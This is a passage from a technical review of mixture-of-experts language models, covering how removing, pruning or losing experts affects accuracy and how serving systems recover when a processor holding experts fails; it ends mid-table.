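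The size of the output probably matters too. OLMoE's gate weights are small, and the model doesn't scale them up when fewer experts run, so a lone expert adds only part of the layer's normal output. This happens in 16 successive layers. Mixtral does rescale its weights, so a lone expert gets a weight of one. With one expert per token instead of two, Mixtral had the right answer in its top ten 86 percent of the time, down from 90 percent. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, because Mixtral lost half of its chosen experts and OLMoE lost seven eighths.

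In Qwen1.5-MoE, the results depended heavily on which expert remained. With only the shared expert and the router's first choice in every layer, the right answer was in the top ten 82 percent of the time. Replacing the first choice with the second reduced that to 4 percent. But blocking the top expert for capitals lowered the score only from 0.71 to 0.68. A next-best expert may be good enough in one layer and still be useless as a replacement in all 24.

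### Removing the neurons that matter to one subject

An expert can contain neurons that matter to different subjects. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* measured how the neurons that matter to each subject are spread across experts in six models. It used nine groups of text: code, plus written-answer and multiple-choice versions of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. For each group, the study scored every neuron by the size of the vectors it added to the residual stream, taking the gate weight into account, and selected the top 6.25 percent in each layer.

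Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of their top neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent for random selection. So each subject has its own set of important neurons, but the sets overlap more than they would by chance.

These neurons are concentrated in certain experts, but other groups use those experts too. For each group, the researchers selected the experts that held disproportionately many of the neurons important to that group alone. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these made up about 16 percent of all experts for a typical group and held 83 percent of its exclusive neurons. On new text, they accounted for 40 percent of the router's choices for their own group and 14 percent for the other groups.

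If an average set of experts that size would receive 16 percent of the choices, then the experts most important to code are chosen almost as often as average on other subjects. Removing them all would take away about one in seven of the experts that a medical text would have used. In Qwen1.5-MoE the two figures were 27 and 23 percent, so removing a subject's experts might disrupt other subjects nearly as much as its own.

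The researchers zeroed the top 10 percent of neurons for one group at a time, in every layer, rather than removing these experts. They then ran tests on that group's subject. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the six models.

| Test | Neurons removed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 87.20 → 0.00 | 96.34 → 0.00 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Maths, written answers | 76.42 → 0.00 | 96.66 → 0.91 |
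| CEval (Chinese exams) | Chinese, written answers | 83.43 → 29.72 | 83.58 → 76.37 |
| CEval (Chinese exams) | Chinese, multiple choice | 83.43 → 26.75 | 83.58 → 39.97 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | Chat, written answers | 77.59 → 34.35 | 83.52 → 77.80 |

Removing the code neurons reduced all six models' scores to at most 0.40 percent on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. The choice of neurons matters, because removing a random 10 percent never lowered a score by more than 15.86 points on any test. Removing the 10 percent that mattered least to all subjects changed the programming and maths scores by less than five points.

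But the researchers ran each damaged model only on tests that matched the removed neurons. Nine sets of neurons and nine tests make 81 possible combinations per model, and they tested 16. They did not, for example, give a medical test to a model without its code neurons.

There are good reasons to expect harm outside the matched subject. At the 6.25 percent level, only 28 to 40 percent of a group's top neurons were exclusive to it, so the removed sets included neurons that several subjects share. The score also favours neurons with large outputs, so the neurons behind the extreme values of super experts may well rank near the top for every subject. If so, removing any group's neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B could ruin its scores on all nine tests, and the zero on HumanEval would be weak evidence of damage specific to code.

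The comparison between answer formats comes closest to testing an unrelated task. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the neurons for written Chinese lowered the score on a multiple-choice Chinese exam by 7 points, while removing those for multiple-choice Chinese lowered it by 44. In this model, the format of the task mattered as much as its subject. Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, fell close to guessing in both cases.

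Accuracy can also hide damage completely. Qwen1.5-MoE scored 14.60 percent on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", because it answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500. Removing its neurons for multiple-choice medicine raised the score to 46.40 percent. The score rose because the model answered "maybe" less often, not because it had become better at medicine. Always answering "yes" would have scored 55.20 percent.

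### What do experts specialize in?

Researchers disagree about what experts do, and each account predicts a different row in the damage table.

| What an expert handles | Likely harm from losing it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow operation, such as closing a bracket | One small skill, which a test of a whole subject would hardly register | Descriptions of experts, checked on matching prompts |
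| General work as part of a "standing committee" | Every subject, while losing a non-member harms some specialist knowledge | Routing weights |
| Tokens with similar vectors | Any text that produces such vectors, whatever its subject | Vectors and router scores |
| A language (first and last layers) or a task (middle layers) | One language, or one task in every language | Routing records and some masking |

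Herbst and colleagues used a language model to write a one-sentence description of each expert. They then chose 30 experts from three layers of OLMoE and generated 20 prompts for each, based only on its description. Every prompt had a word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should make more likely. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the later word or among the eight largest in its layer. But ranking in the top eight is weak evidence because OLMoE's router selects eight experts for each token.

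The control prompts are more informative. When Herbst and colleagues used prompts written for other experts in the same layer, 80 percent of the time the router did not choose the expert being tested, so removing it could hardly have harmed performance in those cases. But the researchers measured each expert's contribution without removing any experts, and they recommend ablation as a further check on descriptions of experts.

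If they are right, a typical damage table lists the wrong tasks. They describe one expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B that responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and one in OLMoE that completes the rules of role-playing games. Removing either would probably not lower scores on tests of arithmetic, French or law, so a researcher could mistake these narrow specialists for redundant experts.

Removing a member of the standing committee should instead harm every task. In the layers that Wang and colleagues highlight, two to five experts received between 30 and 70 percent of the routing weight across all subjects. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" tended to go to these experts, while technical terms went to many different ones. The researchers suggest that the committee handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, but they did not test the effect of removing a member, and they list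 the lack of ablations among the limits of their work.

Results from OLMoE suggest that not every committee member is indispensable. Committee members receive so much routing weight that they should often be the top choice for a token, yet zeroing the top-choice expert did little harm on average in most of the layers that Engmann and colleagues tested. However, they used Wikipedia articles, while the committee was identified using exam questions.

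Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that the router doesn't sort tokens by subject at all. It multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, so the difference between two tokens' scores is that matrix multiplied by the difference between their vectors:

scores of token 1 − scores of token 2 = router matrix × (vector 1 − vector 2)

If the vectors are nearly the same, the scores must be too, and the tokens will usually go to the same experts. But very different vectors can also go to the same experts, because the matrix can give them similar scores. The researchers confirmed both points in five models. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, for instance, the word "apple" went to much the same experts in an everyday sentence as in one about coding. The overlap was smaller in later layers, where the vectors contained more information about the context.

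On this account, subjects can appear to have their own experts because texts about the same subject tend to produce similar vectors. Harm could still cross from one subject to another because unrelated texts can share an expert. But the evidence shows which experts the router chooses, not how much the model's performance depends on them. The researchers add that unrelated texts can use almost the same experts in the deeper layers while the model reads a prompt, yet experts left out at that stage still matter once it starts to write. A damage table based only on reading text would miss the harm that appears during writing.

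The division between languages and tasks comes from *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared how four models routed the same sentences in different languages. Routing differed most between languages in the first and last layers. In the middle layers, sentences in languages the model handled well went to largely the same experts as their English versions.

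They then looked for specialists, which they defined as experts that the router chose much more often for one kind of text than for general English text. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, no expert was a specialist both in other languages and in mathematics or medicine. The definition makes this separation easier to find, because an expert that the router uses heavily for everything can't pass the threshold for anything and so is left out of both lists.

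The researchers tested this account by masking experts. Masking many language specialists in the middle layers did no major harm, and neither did masking task specialists in the first and last layers. Performance dropped sharply when they masked language specialists in the first and last layers or task specialists in the middle layers. They give no scores for these results, and they tested the model on maths and medical questions in many languages, which need both kinds of expert at once. A proper test of containment would also need, for example, maths questions in English with the language specialists masked.

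These accounts are partly compatible. An expert can hold neurons for several subjects, receive more tokens from one of them, and perform one narrow operation on many of those tokens. But the accounts have different implications for how far the harm would spread, and the evidence for them so far comes mostly from observing how the router assigns tokens to experts.

### Tracing single facts to experts

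We can predict the effect of removing experts more precisely for a single fact than for a whole subject. If a few experts store the fact, removing them should make the model lose only that fact. In their study of factual questions in many languages, Bandarkar and colleagues identified the experts for a fact by comparing languages in which the model answered correctly with languages in which it failed. They selected an expert if the router gave it clearly more weight when the answer was right.

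In a test of GLM-4.5-Air, masking the experts chosen for a question removed almost half of the right answers, while masking those chosen for an unrelated question did little more harm than masking random ones. This is some of the best evidence of containment in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

How the researchers chose the experts helps explain the result. They left out the first and last layers, along with about 5 percent of all experts because the router used them for many different questions. Under a looser rule that included more of these generalists, masking did more harm to both the chosen question and other questions. A hardware fault could hit generalists too, so faults may be less contained than this test suggests.

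The method also works only for facts that the model knows in some languages but not in others, and these facts may be the easiest to remove. The researchers tested only factual questions, so the result can't show whether the masked experts also matter for arithmetic or code.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, traced factual recall by disrupting a model and then restoring part of it. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", and measured how strongly it preferred the right next word (Virginia) to a wrong one (Milan). They then weakened this preference by adding random noise to the vectors for the road's name. Finally, they restored one expert's output from before the noise and measured how much of the preference returned.

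The results differed between models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the combined output of all the experts in layer 44 raised the right word's lead by 0.90 points on the model's scoring scale. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, while the other active experts in the layer had very little effect on average. Using expert 69's output from a different fact instead didn't help. So one expert contributed something specific to each fact, though never enough to make the right word the model's first choice.

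In Mixtral, restoring all of layer 19's output raised the lead by 0.46 points, but restoring only the expert the researchers had selected raised it by 0.10, less than restoring the other expert active on the same prompts. The pair the router had chosen did better than random pairs, so the benefit seemed to come from the two experts together. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's many small experts can take on narrower roles than Mixtral's eight large ones, but note that the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

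A fault in Expert 69 is also unlikely to stay contained. To be selected, the expert had to be active for at least half of an initial set of 128 facts. If an expert that helps recall so many unrelated facts failed, recall of all of them would probably suffer. Repairing a model can't show this directly, because an expert's output may help restore an answer that the model could also have reached without it. The researchers did not test what else suffers when the expert is missing.

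### Tests that included other tasks

Some of Li and colleagues' results cover more than one task by accident. The same expert sometimes ranked first for two tasks, so the researchers blocked it in both tests. In one case, two tasks had the same top five experts.

| Model | Experts blocked | Effect on one task | Effect on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Expert 59, layer 20 | Capitals: 0.71 → 0.68 | Birthplaces: 0.85 → 0.84 |
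| Qwen1.5-MoE | The same five, in layers 16 to 19 | First letters: 0.96 → 0.93 | Last letters: 0.27 → 0.12 |
| OLMoE | Expert 56, layer 13 | Capitals: 1.00 → 1.00 | Birthplaces: 0.82 → 0.80 |
| OLMoE | Expert 27, layer 12 | Gender linked to a job: 0.95 → 0.86 | Age linked to a job: 0.36 → 0.40 |

Most of these changes are too small to interpret. The clearest is in Qwen1.5-MoE, where removing the five experts lowered the scores for finding both the first and last letters of a word. These tasks are closely related, so the result doesn't count against containment. However, the apparent harm can vary greatly by task. The model lost 3 percent of its score on first letters, where it had scored high, and more than half of its score on last letters, where it had already scored low.

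The systematic tests that include unrelated tasks mostly concern neurons, not whole experts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each of four domains: formal tasks, language, physics and social tasks. It then replaced the values of one domain's neurons and tested all four domains. Accuracy fell much more on that domain's tasks than on the others. Disabling another domain's neurons also harmed a domain's tasks much less than disabling its own. Both differences were statistically significant for formal tasks, language and physics, but not for social tasks.

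This is a double dissociation, and it fits Li and Subramani's finding that the harm from removing neurons is more specific than the harm from removing whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

An expert is between those two sizes. Each one contains 1,024 neurons in OLMoE and 14,336 in Mixtral. When an expert fails, all of its neurons fail, including those that matter to other subjects. The harm from losing one expert should therefore be less specific to one subject than the harm from losing a hand-picked set of neurons, unless training has grouped each subject's neurons in the same experts. EMO was designed for such grouping, with separate subsets of experts for different domains.

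## Does the damage from several lost experts add up?

The damage from losing several experts does not reliably equal the sum of the damage from losing each one. Losing two experts together can do much more harm even if losing either one alone does little, because the layer sums their outputs and later layers respond to the total. Most of the evidence comes from pruning studies that remove a quarter or half of a model's experts.

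### Why independent faults should add up

Suppose a company's translation service and coding service fail on the same day. If the two services are independent, neither failure makes the other more or less harmful, so the total harm is the sum of the harm each would cause alone.

Dependence between components can make the joint harm larger or smaller than the sum of the separate harms. If two servers hold copies of the same database, losing one does no harm but losing both makes the data unavailable, so the joint harm is larger than the sum. If the translation service needs a dictionary service for every request, losing either one stops translation and losing the second does no further harm, so the joint harm is smaller. The main and backup heads in GPT-2 small are like the two servers, since removing both did more damage than the separate effects combined.

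Additive damage doesn't prove that experts are isolated. Two experts could each harm every task and still do harm that adds up neatly.

### Two experts in one layer

The simplest case is one token in one layer, with zeroing, so that the router brings in no substitutes. Write cᵢ for the contribution of expert i, which is its output multiplied by its gate weight. Zeroing a set of experts changes the layer's output by the sum of their contributions. The squared length of that change is

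‖Σ cᵢ‖² = Σ ‖cᵢ‖² + 2 Σ cᵢ · cⱼ, with the last sum running over each pair once.

The inner product cᵢ · cⱼ is the two lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For two contributions of length 1, the squared errors are:

| Cosine between the two | Each lost alone | Both lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (nearly the same direction) | 1 | 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 1 | 2 |
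| −0.9 (nearly opposite) | 1 | 0.2 |

The squared errors add up only if the contributions are perpendicular. For two contributions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, the joint squared error is 3.8, while the separate squared errors sum to 2. The length of the joint error is √3.8, or about 1.95, and it can never exceed the sum of the separate lengths. Squared error is the better guide if later layers absorb small changes but not large ones.

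Two experts interact in this way only at tokens that use both. If Qwen3-30B-A3B picked 8 of its 128 experts at random for each token, any given pair would be used together at about one token in 290. But removing half the experts makes a typical token lose about four of its eight, so six pairs can interact. If each lost contribution has length 1 and the cosine between each pair is 0.3, the total squared error is 7.6, compared with 4 if the contributions were perpendicular.

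The formula leaves out interactions between layers, where losing an expert in one layer changes the input to experts in the next. It also measures error in the residual stream rather than harm to the model's answers. In Engmann and colleagues' test of OLMoE's last layer, zeroing two experts raised the loss almost twice as much as zeroing one, which is close to additive, though the second expert always had the smaller gate weight.

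### Scoring experts one at a time

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, give each expert a score:

score of expert j = average of gⱼ(x) · ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that use expert j

REAP scores each expert by the average distance that zeroing it would move the residual stream at the tokens that use it, then removes the lowest-scoring experts in every layer. Including other tokens in the average would make a specialist with a strong effect on a few tokens look unimportant.

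When expert j is pruned, the router picks a substitute, expert i, and the error from the swap is at most gⱼ(x) · (‖Eⱼ(x)‖ + ‖Eᵢ(x)‖). The substitute varies from token to token, so REAP uses only the removed expert's term, gⱼ(x) · ‖Eⱼ(x)‖. Ranking experts by separate scores also assumes that the damage from removing several experts is the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

### Adding the pairs

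Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, drop that assumption. Their method, HOPE, builds a table for each layer with an entry for every pair of experts:

Fᵢⱼ = average of gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖ · gⱼ(x)‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that use both

HOPE then looks for the set of experts whose entries in the table have the smallest total. Suppose a layer has to lose two of three experts. A and B each contribute a vector of length 1, and the router always picks them together. C contributes a vector of length 1.2, and the router never picks it with A or B. REAP removes A and B because they have the lowest scores, but their entries total 1 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. HOPE removes C and one of the others, for a total of 1 + 1.44 = 2.44.

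HOPE's table multiplies the lengths of the experts' contributions and leaves out the cosine, as if all the contributions pointed in the same direction. This gives an upper limit on the error. Two experts that cancel each other out therefore get the same penalty as two that reinforce each other. In GLM-4.5-Air, the entries for pairs average 33 percent of those for single experts. This shows that experts used together both contribute a good deal, but it doesn't show whether their contributions are aligned.

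Tseng and colleagues compared HOPE with four other methods on three models of up to 122 billion parameters. With half the experts removed, HOPE had an average rank of 1.58 and REAP came second with 2.42. The whole lead comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test in which the model fixes problems in real software over many steps. HOPE beat REAP there in all six comparisons, by 2.8 points on average and 6.1 at most. On the other tests, which cover mathematics, knowledge and shorter coding problems, the two methods tied with an average rank of 1.67.

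A simpler score that ignores both gate weights and pairs beat HOPE on SWE-Bench Pro in the largest model, by 48.3 to 43.8 percent with one set of data and 51.8 to 50.6 percent with another. Information about pairs helps to predict what a model will lose, as one would expect if experts' effects aren't independent, but it doesn't help everywhere. Comparing pruning methods is also an indirect test of whether damage adds up. A direct test would remove expert A alone, expert B alone, and then both together, and compare the harm on the same tasks.

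### Does harm grow faster than the number of experts lost?

The damage seems to add up, and to grow faster than the number of experts removed. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty, 2026) included random pruning as a baseline. Removing a random quarter of the experts lowered gpt-oss-20b's average performance by 4.6 percent, and removing a second quarter lowered it by another 11.5 percent. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the drops were 8.2 and 13.0 percent. If the damage were simply additive, the two drops would have been equal in each model.

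However, Goel and colleagues measured this after a short round of further training, which may repair small damage more completely than large damage. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, found a similar pattern in OLMoE without further training. Removing the first quarter of the experts lowered scores on six common-sense tests by 5.0 points, and removing the second quarter lowered them by a further 15.7. But their method removed the least important experts first, so removing the second quarter would have lowered scores more even if the damage were additive.

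### Which abilities fail first?

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed 8 of the 32 experts in every layer of gpt-oss-20b. They tried several ways of choosing them, including their own method, MESA, which protects whichever subject is losing the largest share of its routing weight. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Intact | Random | Lowest routing weight | REAP | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
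| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 76.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64.5 | 49.8 | 56.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 88.9 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 84.0 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| ARC-easy (science questions) | 98.3 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

Removing experts can greatly lower scores on the hardest tests while barely changing scores on ARC-easy. Random removal lowered the AIME score by 43 points and the ARC-easy score by 2. AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, but a 43-point drop still amounts to 13 questions.

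Which hard test is hurt most depends on which experts are removed. Removing the experts chosen by REAP preserved the AIME score but lowered the GPQA score by 17 points, while removing those with the lowest routing weight hurt AIME most. A general fall in quality can't explain this double dissociation.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to what they call over-dispersed routing. They report that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with an unusually strong load-balancing penalty, which leaves the router's scores for each token nearly even. Scores based on routing are then a poor guide to which experts matter. But their other results suggest that uneven losses aren't limited to models with over-dispersed routing. Google's Gemma 4 26B isn't over-dispersed by their measure, yet when they pruned a quarter of its experts with REAP, it lost 40 points on AIME and less than 1 point on GSM8K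 and ARC-easy.

The damage to gpt-oss-20b would not have been visible from perplexity alone. Random expert removal did the most harm on AIME, but it lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 126 to 41, which looks like a large improvement.

Lasby and colleagues' results seem to contradict the idea that hard, long tasks fail first. The table shows percentage scores before and after REAP removed half the experts.

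| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.5-Air | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 55.8 → 54.1 | 58.0 → 51.5 | 63.1 → 62.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 85.7 | 88.2 → 85.7 | not tested |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | not tested | not tested | 55.4 → 57.6 |
| Using tools over several turns | not tested | not tested | 35.5 → 16.4 |
| Multiple choice | 72.1 → 50.3 | 74.7 → 55.4 | 78.0 → 64.3 |

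Multiple-choice scores fell far more here than code or mathematics scores, probably because of the calibration data, the sample text run through a model to score its experts. Lasby and colleagues used coding data for the coding tests and mathematics data for the mathematics tests, but the multiple-choice scores in the table come from models pruned with data unrelated to most of the questions.

Long answers appear to be a weak point for pruned reasoning models. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, pruned DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which have the same architecture. When they kept only the quarter of experts with the most gate weight, R1's score on AIME 2024 fell from 77.1 to 2.7, while V3's fell only from 55.7 to 44.0. They suggest that a pruned reasoning model may keep its knowledge of a subject but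 lose the ability to write at length.

### The calibration data decide what is lost

Dong and colleagues also cut DeepSeek-R1 to half its experts using 25 worked examples from a single domain, then tested it on other domains. They scored each expert much as REAP does, but gave more weight to the tokens that the experts change most.

| Domain of the examples | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA | Operating-system tasks | Medical exam | Finance exam |
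|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 75.9 | 57.5 |

The model pruned for mathematics was as good at mathematics as before, but its medical score halved and it could hardly do the operating-system tasks. When the 25 examples came from the operating-system tasks instead, the pruned model scored 37.9 on them, so those tasks didn't inherently need more experts.

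In another experiment, Dong and colleagues removed only the experts that ranked in the top half for one domain but not for either of the other two. This is closer to a test of containment, because it targets one domain and measures the effect on the others.

| Experts removed | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
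| Coding only | 78.7 | 55.7 | 71.7 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 61.1 | 59.1 |

Each removal lowered the score in its own domain by 8 to 12 points and changed the other scores by no more than 2.3. Of the tables showing damage from removing whole experts in an ordinary model, this one looks most like contained failure. But the selection rule excluded every expert that another tested domain relied on heavily, and a real fault could hit those experts too. The table also has no random control and covers only three domains. Removing two of these sets of experts at once would show whether damage adds up across domains.

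Using general web text to select experts can severely damage a model's math and coding performance. When Dong and colleagues used it to select half of DeepSeek-R1's experts, the model scored zero on both AIME and LiveCodeBench. Lasby and colleagues also found that coding scores collapsed when they used web text, in some models to zero.

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, found much less sensitivity to the choice of calibration data. They removed a quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-20b, choosing which ones to remove with either competition mathematics or web text. The model pruned with mathematics scored 40.8 percent on a mathematics test and 58.5 percent on MMLU, while the one pruned with web text scored 38.9 and 61.7 percent. English calibration data also worked about as well as data in the test's own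 language, across seven languages, until they removed more experts.

The milder pruning probably explains part of the disagreement, and the tests may explain more. The intact model scored only 56.3 percent on MMLU in Salim and colleagues' study, compared with 84.0 percent in Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' study, so Salim and colleagues probably gave it little chance to reason. If so, their test would miss damage to long answers, where web text did the most harm elsewhere.

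### What pruning can reveal about faults

A pruning study looks for experts the model can do without, whereas a fault can hit any expert. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 67.2 percent over eight tests when intact. It averaged 66.6 percent after Dong and colleagues removed half the experts using their own selection method, but 17.4 percent after they removed a random half. Showing that a model works with a selected half of its experts therefore doesn't show that it would work with a random half.

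Many studies also repair the model before testing it. Goel and colleagues trained the attention layers to compensate for the missing experts. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons*, made a repair without training by moving neurons from the dropped experts into the most similar surviving experts. Mixtral's average score fell only from 80.9 to 80.0 after two of its eight experts were removed, but the model still used some of their neurons, and the tests needed only short answers.

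In *LightMoE*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026) replaced the least-used experts with small trainable modules and then trained the model on the task. Performance on mathematics still dropped sharply when they replaced many experts. They take this as a sign that even seldom-used experts can hold fundamental abilities.

Like masking, pruning also provides no evidence about an expert that stays in use and produces wrong outputs.

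Bad pruning results are more informative about random expert loss than good ones. If a model fails a task even when engineers carefully choose which experts to remove, it will probably also fail after losing the same number at random. There can be exceptions on individual tasks, because a pruning score can keep experts that matter for other abilities. For example, gpt-oss-20b did slightly worse on GPQA when REAP chose which experts to remove than when they were chosen at random.

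## What happens when a machine holding experts stops or computes wrongly?

When one machine that holds experts stops, the whole model usually stops answering. Several systems can restore it within seconds, either by using spare copies of the lost experts or by running without them. A machine that keeps running but computes wrong numbers is a harder problem, because these systems detect stopped machines but don't check the numbers.

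### Why one processor can stop a whole model

A large mixture-of-experts model doesn't fit on one processor. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-as-a-Service*, put the minimum for DeepSeek-V3 at 16 GPUs (the processors that run most AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the minimum for Kimi-K2 at 32. Expert parallelism means spreading the experts over many processors, so that each holds a few experts from every layer. The work for one layer then takes four steps:

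1. The processor that handles a request runs the attention part and the router.
2. It sends each token's vector to the processors that hold the chosen experts.
3. Those processors run the experts and send the outputs back.
4. The original processor scales the outputs by their gate weights and adds them to the residual stream.

A request can't start the next layer until all its chosen experts have returned their outputs. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* that the processors holding the experts also wait, because they work most efficiently when they process tokens from many requests in one batch. If one processor stops working, the processors waiting for it stall, and soon so do the processors waiting for them. The communication software often makes this worse because it fixes the group's membership when the model starts and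 aborts the whole group if one member disappears.

A dead processor affects requests on every subject, because almost every token needs that processor in at least one layer. Suppose 32 processors share the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V3, with eight on each, and the router picks eight experts at random for every token. In any one layer, a token has a 23 percent chance of needing a given processor. Over the model's 58 layers with experts, it needs that processor about 13 times, and the chance that it never does is less than one in a million.

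Failures are common in large GPU clusters. Zhang and colleagues cite a measurement that the average multi-GPU server is available 99.5 percent of the time. With 40 such servers, at least one is down about 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). Liu and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 failures a week in a cluster of 4,096 GPUs.

One defence, similar to the bulkheads that separate connection pools, is to run several complete copies of the model, each on its own group of processors. When a processor fails, Anyscale's serving software takes the processor's whole group out of service and rebuilds it while the other groups keep handling requests. This limits the damage to one group, but a single faulty processor still removes all of that group's capacity.

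### An exact copy can take over from a lost expert

Experts are easier to replace than the attention part of a model. For each conversation, attention stores a key-value cache, which holds numbers computed from every earlier token. An expert stores nothing between tokens. Its output depends only on its weights and the vector it receives, so another processor with the same weights can compute the same result.

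Zhang and colleagues estimate the length of an interruption as the time to restart the failed processor plus the time to redo the lost work. For Mixtral on 16 GPUs, they measured 18.5 seconds to restart and 0.85 milliseconds per layer for each token of the answer. If a processor with experts fails, the system has to redo one layer, which adds almost nothing to the restart time. If a processor with attention fails after 1,000 tokens, the system has to redo all 32 layers for each token, which adds about 27 seconds.

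Their own system, Tarragon, also avoids the restart. It keeps inactive copies of experts in spare GPU memory. If an expert's processor doesn't respond in time, the processor waiting for its output sends the same vectors to a copy. This cut the interruption from about 64 seconds to 0.3 seconds when a processor holding experts failed. When a processor computing attention failed, the interruption fell to 0.4 seconds, because Tarragon continually saves the key-value cache elsewhere.

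*Expert-as-a-Service* goes furthest in treating experts like separate services. Each expert server runs independently, responds to requests over the network, and sends regular signals, or heartbeats, to a monitor. If a heartbeat stops or a request times out, the caller removes the server from its list and resends the request to a server with a copy of the expert. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with 64 GPUs generating answers and disabled ten random GPUs, one at a time. Generation slowed by less than 2 percent, while the standard systems they compared it with had to restart the whole group.

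This design meets most of the criteria for a contained failure. Other requests continue, callers can detect that a server has failed, and engineers can add a new server without restarting the rest. But the design separates only the machines, and nothing isolates the rest of the model from the output of a working server. Liu and colleagues measured speed and not the quality of answers, which is reasonable as long as a copy of every expert survives. If the last copy of an expert disappears, the model loses that expert as it would in an ablation experiment.

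The design may also be hard to use with the largest models. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) points out that a server has to collect many tokens before it can run experts efficiently, and waiting for them may make responses later than promised. According to the paper, expert services are considerably more practical for smaller models.

### How ReviveMoE recovers from a failure

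*ReviveMoE*, the system that Li and colleagues built for Huawei's cloud, can also continue without a lost expert. It handles the failure of a single processor in these steps:

1. **Detection.** A monitor reads fault reports from the processors, graded from level 1 (harmless) to level 6 (isolate the processor). The central program also expects a heartbeat from each worker process.
2. **Pause.** All processors stop generating text.
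3. **Moving the requests.** The key-value cache on the failed processor is gone, but ordinary memory still holds the tokens of each conversation. A healthy processor receives the prompt and the answer so far, reads them again as one long prompt, and continues from there. The other processors undo their unfinished step.
4. **Replacing the experts.** If the failed processor held experts, the system uses one of the three methods described below.
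5. **Reconnection.** The system rebuilds the communication group without the failed processor and loads instructions that engineers prepared in advance for the smaller group. Preparing them from scratch would take 12.9 minutes.

The simplest method in step 4 is to use spare copies of the lost experts. Operators often keep copies to share the work of busy experts, so the system only has to remove the failed processor from its list of expert locations. Without copies, a processor that runs attention can drop its attention weights and load the lost experts from disk. The remaining option is masking, where the router picks the next-best experts instead.

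Li and colleagues simulated the failure of one of 80 Huawei processors running DeepSeek V3. A full restart took 83.1 seconds, while recovery took 10.2 seconds. Switching roles saved only 36.6 percent of the restart time because loading the weights alone took 40.6 seconds. Masking was about as fast as using spare copies, since both only change a list, but masking needs no extra memory.

Li and colleagues suggest combining the methods. The model could continue with some experts masked while another processor loads the lost ones in the background. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much worse the answers get.

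### How much accuracy DeepSeek V3 loses

Li and colleagues measured the effect of losing experts by masking between 1/64 and half of DeepSeek V3's experts and running ten tests. They removed the same-numbered experts from every layer at once. Losing 1/32 of the experts, or eight per layer, corresponds to the failure of one processor out of 32.

They chose which experts to mask in two ways. To create a difficult case, they counted how often each test used each expert and masked the most-used ones before running the same test. To spread the loss more evenly, they masked experts at regular intervals, such as every second one. The table shows scores for six of the tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

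| Test | Intact | 1/32 lost, most used | 1/4 lost, most used | 1/2 lost, most used | 1/2 lost, every second one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.641 | 0.650 | 0.318 | 0.111 | 0.523 |
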